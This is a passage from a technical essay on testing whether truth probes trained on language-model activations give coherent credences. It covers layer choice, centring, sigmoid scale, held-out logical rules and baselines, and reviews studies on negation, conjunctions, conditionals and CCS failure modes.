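A network has an activation for every token at every layer, so the researcher has to choose which ones to probe. Burns and colleagues used the last token in the last layer. For models with both an encoder, which reads the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer, they generally used whichever part gave the lower CCS loss. Dies and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and kept the layer whose probabilities best fitted held-out labelled statements. Their main probe uses the activations of all the tokens in a statement, while two others use only the last token's. Sadiekh and colleagues report results for every layer. They use the last token in decoders, where only that token can draw on the whole sentence, and the first token in encoders, where every token can.

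A researcher who tries forty layers and reports the one with the smallest coherence violations has chosen the probe because it does well on the check. It is safer to choose the layer using claims with known answers and keep it fixed during the coherence check.

CCS centres the activations by subtracting each half's average activation from that half of the contrast pairs, and this also affects what the check can find. After centring, a linear probe's average score is the same for both halves and equals its constant b. Suppose a probe adds 2 to the score of every claim that contains "not". Centring affirmative and negated claims separately removes this addition and the violations it caused. A check on centred activations can therefore detect only violations that vary from pair to pair, so the researcher must say whether she centred the activations.

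Centring also works best when about half of the affirmative claims are true. Burns and colleagues balanced their labels, but nobody can do this for open questions. Suppose a probe scores every true claim at 1 and every false claim at −1, and nine out of ten affirmative claims in a batch are true. The average affirmative score is 0.8, so centring lowers the score of a true claim from 1 to 0.2 and its credence from 0.73 to 0.55. The score of its negation rises from −1 to −0.2, so the two credences still sum to one, even though the other claims in the batch have changed both.

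Researchers often divide each half by its standard deviation as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds a clustering step, meant to remove prominent features that ordinary centring leaves in place.

### The scale of the sigmoid

Multiplying a probe's weights and constant by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the claims or which side of 0.5 each credence falls on. Accuracy therefore stays the same, but the coherence violations change. The table shows this for a claim with a score of 2 whose negation has a score of −1.

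| Multiplier | p(A) | p(not A) | Raw gap | Arbitrage metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.150 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

With a failure threshold of 0.01 on the arbitrage metric, the probe fails at its original scale and passes at the other two. A small multiplier pushes every credence towards 0.5, and a large one pushes each towards 0 or 1. The large multiplier hides the conflict only because the two scores have opposite signs. If both were positive, both credences would approach 1 and the gap would grow.

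To set the scale, Dies and colleagues hold out about 20 per cent of their labelled statements and fit a logistic regression to them that turns raw scores into probabilities. On open questions, the researcher has to assume that a scale fitted to settled facts still applies. She can also report how often the probe puts a claim and its negation on the same side of 0.5, because the multiplier doesn't affect that number.

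### Held-out rules

A held-out rule is one that the researcher used neither to train the probe nor to select it. CCS trains a probe to satisfy the negation rule. Burns and colleagues ran this training ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, so they used the negation rule for selection too. If such a probe also satisfies negation on new claims, its training has generalised, but this is little evidence that it tracks truth. Stronger evidence has to come from held-out rules, such as those for conjunction, implication or partitions.

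For example, suppose CCS has found truth but with the two sides swapped, so that the probe gives 0.1 to true claims and 0.9 to false ones. It passes every negation check. But if A is true and B is false, the probe gives 0.1 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.9 to the false claim "A and B". The conjunction rule allows at most 0.1 for "A and B", so the probe fails by 0.8. If the researcher had already used conjunctions to decide which side meant "true", as Burns and colleagues suggest is possible, this rule would no longer be held out either.

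A probe can learn a rule indirectly from its labels. Nearly half of the statements in Dies and colleagues' data are negated, so their probes learned from examples that "is located in" and "is not located in" take opposite labels. They also trained a separate probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P", labeled using a truth table from the same logic as their coherence conditions. We should expect training of this kind to produce some coherence.

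### Baselines

The simplest baseline is a probe that returns 0.5 for everything. It does surprisingly well.

| Rule | What a constant 0.5 gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Passes |
| Paraphrase and implication | Equal credences | Passes |
| Conjunction bounds | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Passes |
| Total probability | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Passes |
| Three-way partition | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Fails |
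| Product | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against 0.5 for "A and B" | Fails |

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes the second term of the CCS loss as a guard against assigning 0.5 to every claim. A coherence check has no such term, so it should include a partition of three or more claims or the product rule, either of which would expose this solution. Even that may not be enough, because Li and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy every rule in their set by answering 1/3 whenever they ask about one label and 2/3 whenever they ask about its complement, without using any information about the item. The researcher must therefore also show that the credences are informative, for instance by measuring accuracy on similar questions with known answers.

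Another baseline is a random direction. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* uses a probe with random parameters as a floor for accuracy, because such a probe has learned nothing from the data. For a coherence check, the random probe's scores need the same spread as the real probe's. If its weights were small, it would return about 0.5 for every claim and pass the negation check only because 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1. A random probe with a realistic spread will often give a claim and its negation similar scores, because the two texts share most of their words.

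The violations must also exceed repeat noise, which Li and colleagues estimate by asking every question twice. For each claim and its negation, they add the two credences and find how much this sum changes between the first and second asking. They divide the change by √2 because the difference between two equally noisy sums varies √2 times as much as either sum. The average result is the violation that a coherent system would show from noise alone.

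A trained probe always gives the same credence for the same activations, so the researcher can estimate noise by training the probe several times, with different starting values or samples of the training data, and measuring the spread of the results. Burns and colleagues trained ten times but kept the best run, and Sadiekh and colleagues averaged ten runs.

### Controls for confidence, double negation and noise

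Li and colleagues tested output probabilities rather than a probe, but most of their controls would also apply to a probe. They compared TypeSafe's Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. For Qwen, they used both the probability that its answer begins with "yes" rather than "no" and a probability that it writes out. The 160 items came from a set of sentence pairs and a set of biomedical questions, and yielded 480 pairs of a claim and its negation.

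| Readout | Mean gap | Mean gap with its sign | Pairs on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 32 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | −0.264 | 200 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 57 |

Jev might have looked more coherent only because it was more confident, since credences near 0 and 1 leave less room for a gap. Li and colleagues therefore compared the two on 253 pairs in which Jev's credence in the affirmative claim was within 0.10 of Qwen's first-word readout. The mean gaps were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen, a difference as large as before. Double negation didn't explain the difference either, since the gaps were 0.057 for Jev and 0.385 for Qwen without the labels "contradiction" and "negative".

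Jev's repeat noise was 0.013, about a fifth of its violation. Averaging its two answers to each question reduced the violation only from 0.064 to 0.063, so noise explains little of Jev's incoherence. Jev is still less incoherent than Qwen.

Li and colleagues also located the error without an answer key. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so coherent credences in the single-label claims must average 1/3, whichever label is right. Jev's averaged 0.380, which accounts for the total of 1.14 that Kato cites. Its credences in claims with "not" averaged within 0.01 of the required 2/3, so most of the systematic error in the negation pairs came from the affirmative claims. Qwen's first-word credences were too low by 0.169 for "not X" and by 0.232 for "either Y or Z", which describes the same event without the word "not", so that word alone can't have caused the problem.

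The study has no paraphrase control, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Jev's credences in "not X" and "either Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the negation violation. Some of the apparent incoherence may therefore be sensitivity to wording. Dies and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in probes, which gave different estimates for "x and P" and "P and x".

### Replacing the word "not"

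Polarity-Aware CCS, the method of Sadiekh and colleagues, tests probes. They trained CCS probes on 16 models, from 110 million to 9 billion parameters, using statements that they classed as safe or harmful rather than true or false. Each safe statement has a harmful counterpart, and both appear once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No". CCS training makes the "Yes" and "No" versions of a statement consistent. The check compares each statement with its counterpart, which the training loss doesn't do.

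They use two scores. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

Polar Consistency compares agreement with one statement to rejection of the other. Ideally, it is close to zero. It is negative if the probe prefers one statement when "Yes" follows and the other when "No" follows.

Neither score measures coherence alone. If the probe is perfectly coherent and gives the safe statement a credence of q, the Contradiction Index is 2q(1 − q), which is 0.18 for q = 0.9 and 0.5 for q = 0.5. A constant output of 0.5 scores 0.5 on this index and a perfect zero on Polar Consistency. For large models, where probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75 per cent accuracy, the medians were 0.41 on the Contradiction Index and 0.055 on Polar Consistency, so the constant does almost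 as well on the first score and better on the second. Sadiekh and colleagues warn that the outputs are not probabilities in the classical sense.

Their control is more useful than their scores. In one set of 1,250 statements, the members of each pair differ by the word "not". A control set replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In large models, this replacement changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. Switching instead to a set that also contained rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes were evidently not just responding to an extra token. But a probe that responded to the word "not" itself, regardless of the sentence's meaning, could show the same pattern. Ruling that out requires negations that don't contain the word, such as Li and colleagues' "either Y or Z".

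### Model, probe or question?

Matta and colleagues argue that a violation shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the confidence estimate doesn't reflect them faithfully, or both. They propose using paraphrases to distinguish these causes. If an estimate stays the same when the question is reworded but still breaks the rules, they attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs.

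A probe can be the source of incoherence even when its credences are stable under paraphrase. Suppose it gives 0.8 to every paraphrase of a claim and 0.6 to every paraphrase of its denial, because it responds weakly to negation however the negation is worded. Stability can also be trivial. Matta and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence hardly changed between paraphrases because it was nearly always close to 1, which also made it look good on the product rule, since 1 × 1 = 1.

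Their data may illustrate the third possible cause, a badly formed question. They compare two-step questions with their second steps. An example would be "What is the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born?" and "What is the capital of Poland?" They reason that the two-step question is harder, so a coherent model can't be more confident about it than about the second step. In their main test, which measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the model broke this rule on 31 per cent of questions. But a model that firmly believes Curie was born in France could be very sure of "Paris" and less sure of Poland's capital. It would be wrong about Curie without being incoherent, so some of the 31 per cent may not be real violations.

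Each cause calls for a different control.

| Control | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Reviewers check the logical relation without seeing the credences | A badly formed question from a fault in the model or probe |
| Paraphrases, including negations without "not" | Sensitivity to particular words from a conflict between the claims |
| Repeated training of the same probe | Chance in the training from a stable violation |
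| Different kinds of probe on the same model and claims | A fault in one probe from a fault in the model or one shared by all the probes |

In Dies and colleagues' study, the mass-mean probe was further from coherence than the main probe on the same models and statements. Another probe that also used only the last token gave results close to the main probe's, so the extra incoherence must come from the mass-mean probe itself rather than from using only the last token. Li and colleagues' results for Qwen also suggest that the readout can introduce incoherence. One readout gave sums well below one and the other gave sums above one, and both can't faithfully reflect a single set of beliefs.

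If several probes show the same violation, there is stronger evidence that the model itself is incoherent. This evidence is not conclusive, because probes trained on the same statements can learn the same mistake. Training them on different kinds of statements makes this less likely.

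## Do existing probes pass coherence checks?

Most studies of truth probes don't check coherence directly. The researchers train a probe on simple statements, alter the statements logically, for instance by adding "not", and test whether the probe still separates true from false. They usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one.

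Measuring AUROC separately on affirmative and negated statements is a weaker test than checking coherence. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every true statement and 0.6 to every false one, whether or not the statement is negated. Its AUROC is 1 on both sets, but its credences in a claim and its negation always sum to 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, when they should sum to 1.

A drop in AUROC on negated statements can show that a probe is incoherent. If a probe obeys the negation rule, its credence in "not A" is 1 − p(A), so it ranks the negations in the opposite order to the original claims. Their truth values are also reversed, so the AUROC must be the same for both sets. A probe with an AUROC of 1 on some claims and 0.7 on their negations must break the negation rule for at least some of them, though the AUROC doesn't show by how much.

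### Negation

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The first warning came in 2023, when Levinstein and Herrmann found that this kind of probe failed on negated versions of the statements. Schouten and colleagues note that the CCS probes also failed, even when the training data included negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues explained the failure in 2024 with two directions in activation space. The polarity-invariant direction separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-dependent direction puts true affirmative statements on the same side as false negated ones. Both directions separate true affirmative statements from false ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements is likely to use both.

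In a simplified calculation, let g be the contribution of the polarity-invariant direction to the probe's score, and k that of the polarity-dependent direction. A true affirmative claim A scores g + k, and its false negation scores k − g. The table shows the resulting credences for four combinations of g and k that give A the same credence.

| g | k | p(A) | p(not A) | Sum | AUROC on negated claims |
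|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.68 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1 |

In the third row, the probe separates true from false negations perfectly, but its credences in A and "not A" still sum to 1.22.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, the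 probes did well on both.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of it and the polarity-invariant direction about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. In later layers, the polarity-invariant direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

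The probes on early layers may be responding to whether the city and the country are associated. "Paris" and "France" are, so this feature would mark "Paris is in France" as true. It would also mark "Paris is not in France" as true if the network had not yet processed the "not". A researcher who chose her layer by accuracy on affirmative statements alone could pick layer 4 and get a probe that gives high credence to both statements.

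### Is the model or the probe at fault?

Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the inconsistency on the probing methods, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that it lies in the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. The tests covered eight Llama models and six topics, including cities, inventors and Spanish translations.

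| Model | Topics on which the probes generalised to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, the four probes performed almost equally well, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of probe. The probes also did not create the truth direction themselves. When Bao and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

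However, Bao and colleagues set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. A probe could therefore pass with 0.6 on the negated statements. If it scored close to 1 on the affirmative versions, it would be breaking the negation rule on a topic where it was counted as generalising.

The choice of layer also weakens the evidence against the smaller models. Bao and colleagues used a single layer per model, the one where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each group. For the two 8B models, this was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. A probe at a later layer might have done better on the two topics that failed. Llama-2-7B's result is harder to explain this way, since only the translation statements gave a clear peak at any layer.

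### "And", "or" and counting

Bao and colleagues then trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe did better than chance with both connectives. The probes did noticeably worse with "or" than with "and" on three topics: animals, chemical symbols and translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" statements may be harder for the model to interpret.

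These results don't show that the probes obey the conjunction and disjunction rules. A probe could assign 0.9 to each true part of a compound statement and 0.1 to each false part, then average the two credences whether the parts are joined by "and" or "or".

| Parts | Credence in "A and B" | Is "A and B" true? | Credence in "A or B" | Is "A or B" true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |
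| One true | 0.5 | No | 0.5 | Yes |
| Both false | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | No |

This probe has an AUROC of 1 on conjunctions and disjunctions when they are scored separately. But when only one part is true, the conjunction rule allows at most 0.1 for "A and B", and the disjunction rule requires at least 0.9 for "A or B". The probe gives 0.5 to both, missing each limit by 0.4. A researcher could detect these errors by testing conjunctions and disjunctions together, because the probe would give equal credence to both kinds of statement when only one part is true, although only the disjunctions are true. She could also compare the probe's credence in each compound claim with its credences in the parts.

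Poulis and colleagues studied how a claim's complexity affects the layer at which a probe can read its truth. They trained a separate probe for each task. Conjunctions of two facts about cities became almost perfectly separable in the early to middle layers, much like single facts. Sums became separable much later, as did counting claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". When the list had only two cities, the counting claim behaved like a conjunction, probably because "exactly 2" of two cities means both.

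This is a problem for any coherence check at a fixed layer. At an early-middle layer, the activations may already reveal that Munich and Dortmund are in Germany, but not yet whether exactly two of the five cities are. A probe at that layer could give incoherent credences because the network hasn't finished its computation, and the same model might look more coherent a few layers later. Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model to assess whether a statement is correct changed the truth directions, so a coherence check should use the same instructions for every claim.

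Counting claims would also work well for testing the partition rule. The claims that exactly 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of the cities are in Germany form a partition, so their six credences should sum to one. Poulis and colleagues scored the claims by AUROC, which can't show whether the credences sum to one.

### Premises that should and shouldn't matter

The implication rule compares the credences in two claims that the network reads separately. Schouten and colleagues instead put a premise and a hypothesis in the same text and tested whether the premise changes the credence in the hypothesis as it should. Their SNLI dataset contains descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. A premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". Their other dataset, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions with supporting facts. In both, each premise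 is followed by a statement that it is "correct" or "incorrect".

Their basic quantity is the premise effect, which is the credence in the hypothesis after the premise minus the credence in the hypothesis alone. If "The children are wet" gets 0.5 alone and 0.9 after the premise, the premise effect is 0.4. The effect should be positive when the premise supports the hypothesis and negative when the premise contradicts it. The first error score adds up the effects that have the wrong sign, and four more scores measure other changes as multiples of the premise effect.

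| Score | What happens to the premise | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random characters replace it | Any change from the hypothesis alone |
| E2 | An unrelated premise replaces it | Any change from the hypothesis alone |
| E3 | The text calls it incorrect | A change in the same direction as when the text calls it correct |
| E4 | The text calls it incorrect | Any difference from when the text calls it correct |

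E3 assumes that the network treats the text as true, while E4 assumes that it relies on its own assessment of the premise regardless of the text. Because these assumptions conflict, no probe that responds to premises can score zero on both.

E3 is the closest of the four to a coherence rule. By the rule of total probability, p(H) is a weighted average of p(H given Q) and p(H given not Q), so it must lie between them. A premise and its denial therefore can't both raise the credence in H. E1 and E2 also assume that gibberish and unrelated facts are not evidence, which coherence alone doesn't require. It would be odd but could still be coherent to treat a random string as evidence that the children were wet.

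The next table gives results for logistic regression probes on Llama2-7B, at the layer where each was most accurate. Schouten and colleagues trained the probes either on hypotheses alone or on hypotheses preceded by their premises.

| Data | Training | Layer | Accuracy | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Hypotheses alone | 16 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science | With premises | 18 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
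| Pictures | Hypotheses alone | 15 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Pictures | With premises | 21 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

The first probe was 93 per cent accurate, but random characters moved its credences about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of the random characters on both kinds of data.

On the picture data, the E3 scores were high even after training with premises. Hypotheses that followed from the premise got an average credence of 0.90 when the premise was labeled correct and 0.81 when it was labeled incorrect. Hypotheses without a premise averaged 0.51. The probe therefore responded strongly to the mention of children playing in water and only weakly to whether the premise was labeled correct. On the science data, the corresponding averages were 0.92 and 0.60, so the label mattered much more.

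The high E3 scores don't quite prove incoherence. A reader who is told that a description is incorrect learns that it is false, but also that somebody proposed it. A rejected description of children in water may still suggest that the picture shows children near water. A coherent reader could therefore find "The children are wet" more likely after reading the rejected description than before.

Premises affected the probes at every layer where the probes did better than chance, so no layer gave an accurate reading of the hypothesis independent of the premise. The type of error varied with training. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, probes on the version trained to follow instructions depended more on whether the text called the premise correct. Errors were not consistently smaller in the larger Llama2-13B than in Llama2-7B.

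Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the network itself uses these directions. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13B, they moved the activations at the end of each premise along the truth direction, towards "false", by the distance between the average true and the average false statement. Credences fell in hypotheses that followed from the premise and rose in hypotheses that contradicted it, as they should if the network now represented the premise as less likely. The largest change was about ten percentage points.

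This suggests that the network uses some of what the probe picks up in its reasoning. But ten points is small compared with the effect of the premises themselves, so the network probably passes on much of the information by other routes. The experiment also used the same direction to move the premise and to measure the hypothesis, so it doesn't show that the network passes only truth along this direction.

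### Coherence with a third truth value

Dies and colleagues come closest to a direct coherence check on probes. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Their probe divides its credence among "true", "false" and "neither". "Neither" is for statements the researchers wrote using invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

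Their separate probe for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P" does the same. The conditional is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same truth value as P. The credences in P, x and the conditional are coherent if a single probability distribution over the nine combinations of truth values for P and x could produce them all.

In the earlier example, a train is late with probability 0.5 in rain and 0.1 otherwise, and the probability of rain is 0.3. Let x be "It will rain" and P be "The train will be late". "Given x, P" is true if it rains and the train is late (probability 0.15), false if it rains and the train is on time (0.15), and neither if it stays dry (0.7). Dies and colleagues prove that credences are coherent exactly when they satisfy four constraints.

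| Constraint | Reason | Train example |
|---|---|---|
| True(given x, P) ≤ True(P) | The conditional is true only if P is true | 0.15 ≤ 0.22 |
| False(given x, P) ≤ False(P) | The conditional is false only if P is false | 0.15 ≤ 0.78 |
| False(x) ≤ Neither(given x, P) | The conditional is neither whenever x is false | 0.7 ≤ 0.7 |
| Neither(given x, P) ≤ Neither(P) + False(x) | The conditional is neither only if P is neither or x is false | 0.7 ≤ 0 + 0.7 |

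The first constraint does not hold for ordinary conditional probabilities, since rain raises the probability of a late train from 0.22 to 0.5. It holds here because the credence in "true" leaves out the days when x is false without rescaling the rest. Dividing 0.15 by 0.30, the total credence in "true" and "false", gives the ordinary value of 0.5.

Dies and colleagues checked almost 30 million pairs of statements. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs were exactly coherent in any combination of model and domain. This low figure exaggerates the incoherence, because the last two constraints can be very narrow. They require the credence that the conditional is neither true nor false to be between False(x) and False(x) + Neither(P). When the probe firmly classes P as true, Neither(P) is close to zero, so the two limits almost coincide and nearly every pair falls outside them. With Llama-3.2-3B on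 cities, 3.4 per cent of pairs fell below the lower limit and 96.6 per cent exceeded the upper one.

The distance to the nearest coherent credences is more informative. Dies and colleagues measure it as the root-mean-square change needed across the nine credences. The median across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. They call these adjustments modest, which seems fair for cities, but averaging over nine credences can make a conflict look small. A distance of 0.062 means a total squared change of 9 × 0.062², or about 0.035. For a claim and its negation to need the same total change, their credences would have to sum to 0.26 more or less than 1.

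Most violations came from the conditional probe putting too much credence on "neither", which happened in 68 to 97 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and domain. Dies and colleagues suggest that reading x first may push the activation for P towards "neither".

### How much of this coherence came from the labels?

At least some of the coherence probably came from the training labels, since the labels on the conditional probe's 6,750 training sentences follow the same truth table as the four constraints. If both probes reproduced their labels perfectly, their credences would be coherent, so the distance partly measures how well the probes learned their task. That would explain why cities, the most clear-cut of the three domains, came out best.

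The probes had to generalise, because no city, medicine or word in the test statements appeared in training. Dies and colleagues also got fairly small distances with a second method. They trained a probe to recognise all nine combinations of truth values and calculated the conditional credences from its output. But this probe also learned from labels that contained the truth values of both statements, so the result doesn't settle the question. A cleaner test would apply the probe trained on single statements to the conditional sentences, without teaching it the truth table.

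The check is even easier to pass because the pairs are selected so that the probe classifies P as true and x as true or neither. A conditional probe that ignored x and repeated the credences for P would satisfy three of the four constraints exactly. It would violate the third only when False(x) exceeded Neither(P), and False(x) is rarely high.

For example, suppose the credences in true, false and neither are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 for P, and 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for x. If the conditional gets the same credences as P, the distance from coherence is about 0.012, less than the median for cities. The actual conditional probe did respond to x. But a probe that ignored the condition could have scored at least as well, so a small distance is little evidence that a probe handles conditions correctly.

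Checking one pair at a time can also miss conflicts across larger sets of credences, like the one in the example of the doctor and the three genes. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't show whether a single probability distribution could have produced all of a model's credences.

### Building the negation rule into the probe

Another approach is to enforce coherence while extracting the credences. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, did this with questions about dice, where the true probabilities are easy to calculate. A typical question is "What is the probability of rolling a 5 on a 6-sided die?", which is paired with a question about rolling any other number.

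Their method is more complex than a linear probe. An encoder network compresses the activation for a question into ten numbers, and a decoder network reconstructs the activation from them. In a second training step, the researchers reverse the sign of the first number, z, and train the decoder to produce the activation for the partner question. This pushes whatever distinguishes an event from its complement into z, which they convert into a probability with the sigmoid function. Since sigmoid(z) and sigmoid(−z) always sum to one, the two probabilities are coherent to the extent that the encoder gives the partner question −z.

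The researchers trained the method on 1,728 pairs of questions, without using any true probabilities, and tested it on 480 pairs about other dice. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Incoherence is the average raw gap, and error is the mean squared difference from the true probability.

| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.137 | 0.093 |
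| Asking the model, then dividing each answer by the pair's sum | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Activations, with both training steps | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| Activations, without the second step | 0.346 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on the true probabilities | 0.854 | 0.465 |

The probabilities from the activations were far more coherent than the model's answers. This advantage disappeared without the second training step, so the improvement came from enforcing the negation rule in that step. Negation was therefore no longer a held-out rule, and the result shows only that the enforcement carried over to new dice. Dividing each answer by its pair's sum also nearly eliminated the incoherence, without using activations. Neither method made the probabilities more accurate.

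Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may lose information when it puts its probabilities into words. The evidence for this is mixed. The recovered probabilities correlated at 0.90 with the model's answers. They came from the last token in the final layer, just before the model would begin its answer, so they may largely be a smoother version of what it was about to say. When the researchers put both questions in one prompt and let the model reason first, its incoherence was practically zero and its error fell to 0.07.

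The linear probe's coherence did not carry over to new dice. On the training questions its incoherence was only 0.0006 and its probabilities were almost perfect, so a test on familiar dice alone would have made it look like the best method. On new dice, the sum of its two credences differed from 1 by an average of 0.85, so they typically summed to about 0.15 or 1.85.

Coherence also failed to identify the best layer. Zhu and colleagues repeated the extraction at nine layers and scored it on the training questions. Incoherence was low at every layer, between 0.014 and 0.038. The recovered probabilities rose with the true ones at layer 29 and above, but fell as the true ones rose at layer 25 and below, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.79. Layer 10 was the most coherent, but the method had reversed the direction of the probability-related feature it found there, an error the negation rule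 can't detect.

### Claims with known answers

The researchers knew the answers to the questions about cities, medicines, word meanings, school science and dice. Two kinds of material come closer to open questions. A model can't see the pictures that the SNLI sentences describe, and nobody can know where the invented city of Norminsk is. But Norminsk has no location to discover, whereas a claim about the 2030 World Cup will turn out true or false.

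Results on settled facts may not carry over, because the network may represent the truth of an open claim only weakly. The earlier probe with g = 2 and k = 1 gives a true claim 0.95 and its negation 0.27. If the same probe is applied to "A European team will win the World Cup", k might stay at 1, because "European team" and "win the World Cup" go together well. But g might be only 0.2, because the network has no settled answer. The credences in the claim and its negation would then be 0.77 and 0.69, and their sum would rise from 1.22 to 1.46. The probe's perfect AUROC on settled facts would not have revealed this problem.

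Probes have also been tested on only a few coherence rules. Zhu and colleagues tested negation on the credences themselves, and Dies and colleagues tested a three-valued rule for conditionals. For conjunction and disjunction, the evidence shows only how well probes separate true statements from false ones. Paraphrases, dates that imply later dates, and partitions of three or more claims have not been tested on these probes. Paleka and colleagues have already written sets of related questions about future events to test forecasting models. A researcher could rewrite these questions as statements, feed them to an open model, and apply a probe to the activations.

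## How much does coherence narrow down what a probe has found?

A probe that passes a coherence check on open questions might be reading truth from the activations, or it might be reading some other feature that obeys the same rules. If negation is the only rule, that other feature can be anything, as Farquhar and colleagues prove for the CCS loss in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

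The proof builds a probe from an irrelevant feature. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The probe returns h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The two terms of the CCS loss are then

(h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The first term is zero because h cancels, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The loss can't be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's final credence in "Yes" is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. A probe that only detects whether the number of letters is even therefore has as low a loss as a perfect truth detector.

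The sigmoid never returns exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers ordinary outputs. It starts with any probe and any list of answers we want it to give. Wherever the probe gives a different answer, we subtract both of its outputs from 1. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the credence in "Yes" falls from 0.85 to 0.15. Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, so the first term of the loss stays the same. The original second term changes because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this bias and correct it by using the smallest distance of either output from 0 or 1. That distance is 0.1 for both pairs, so the corrected loss is 0.02 for both.

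### What training finds in practice

The theorems show that such probes exist, but training might never produce them. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does by adding distractions to the texts. They made a contrast pair from each film review, with one text calling the review positive and the other calling it negative. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each review, to both texts. They trained 50 CCS probes with different starting values on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They also tried two standard methods that use no consistency loss. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters.

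All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50 per cent) when the words were included. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100 per cent accuracy.

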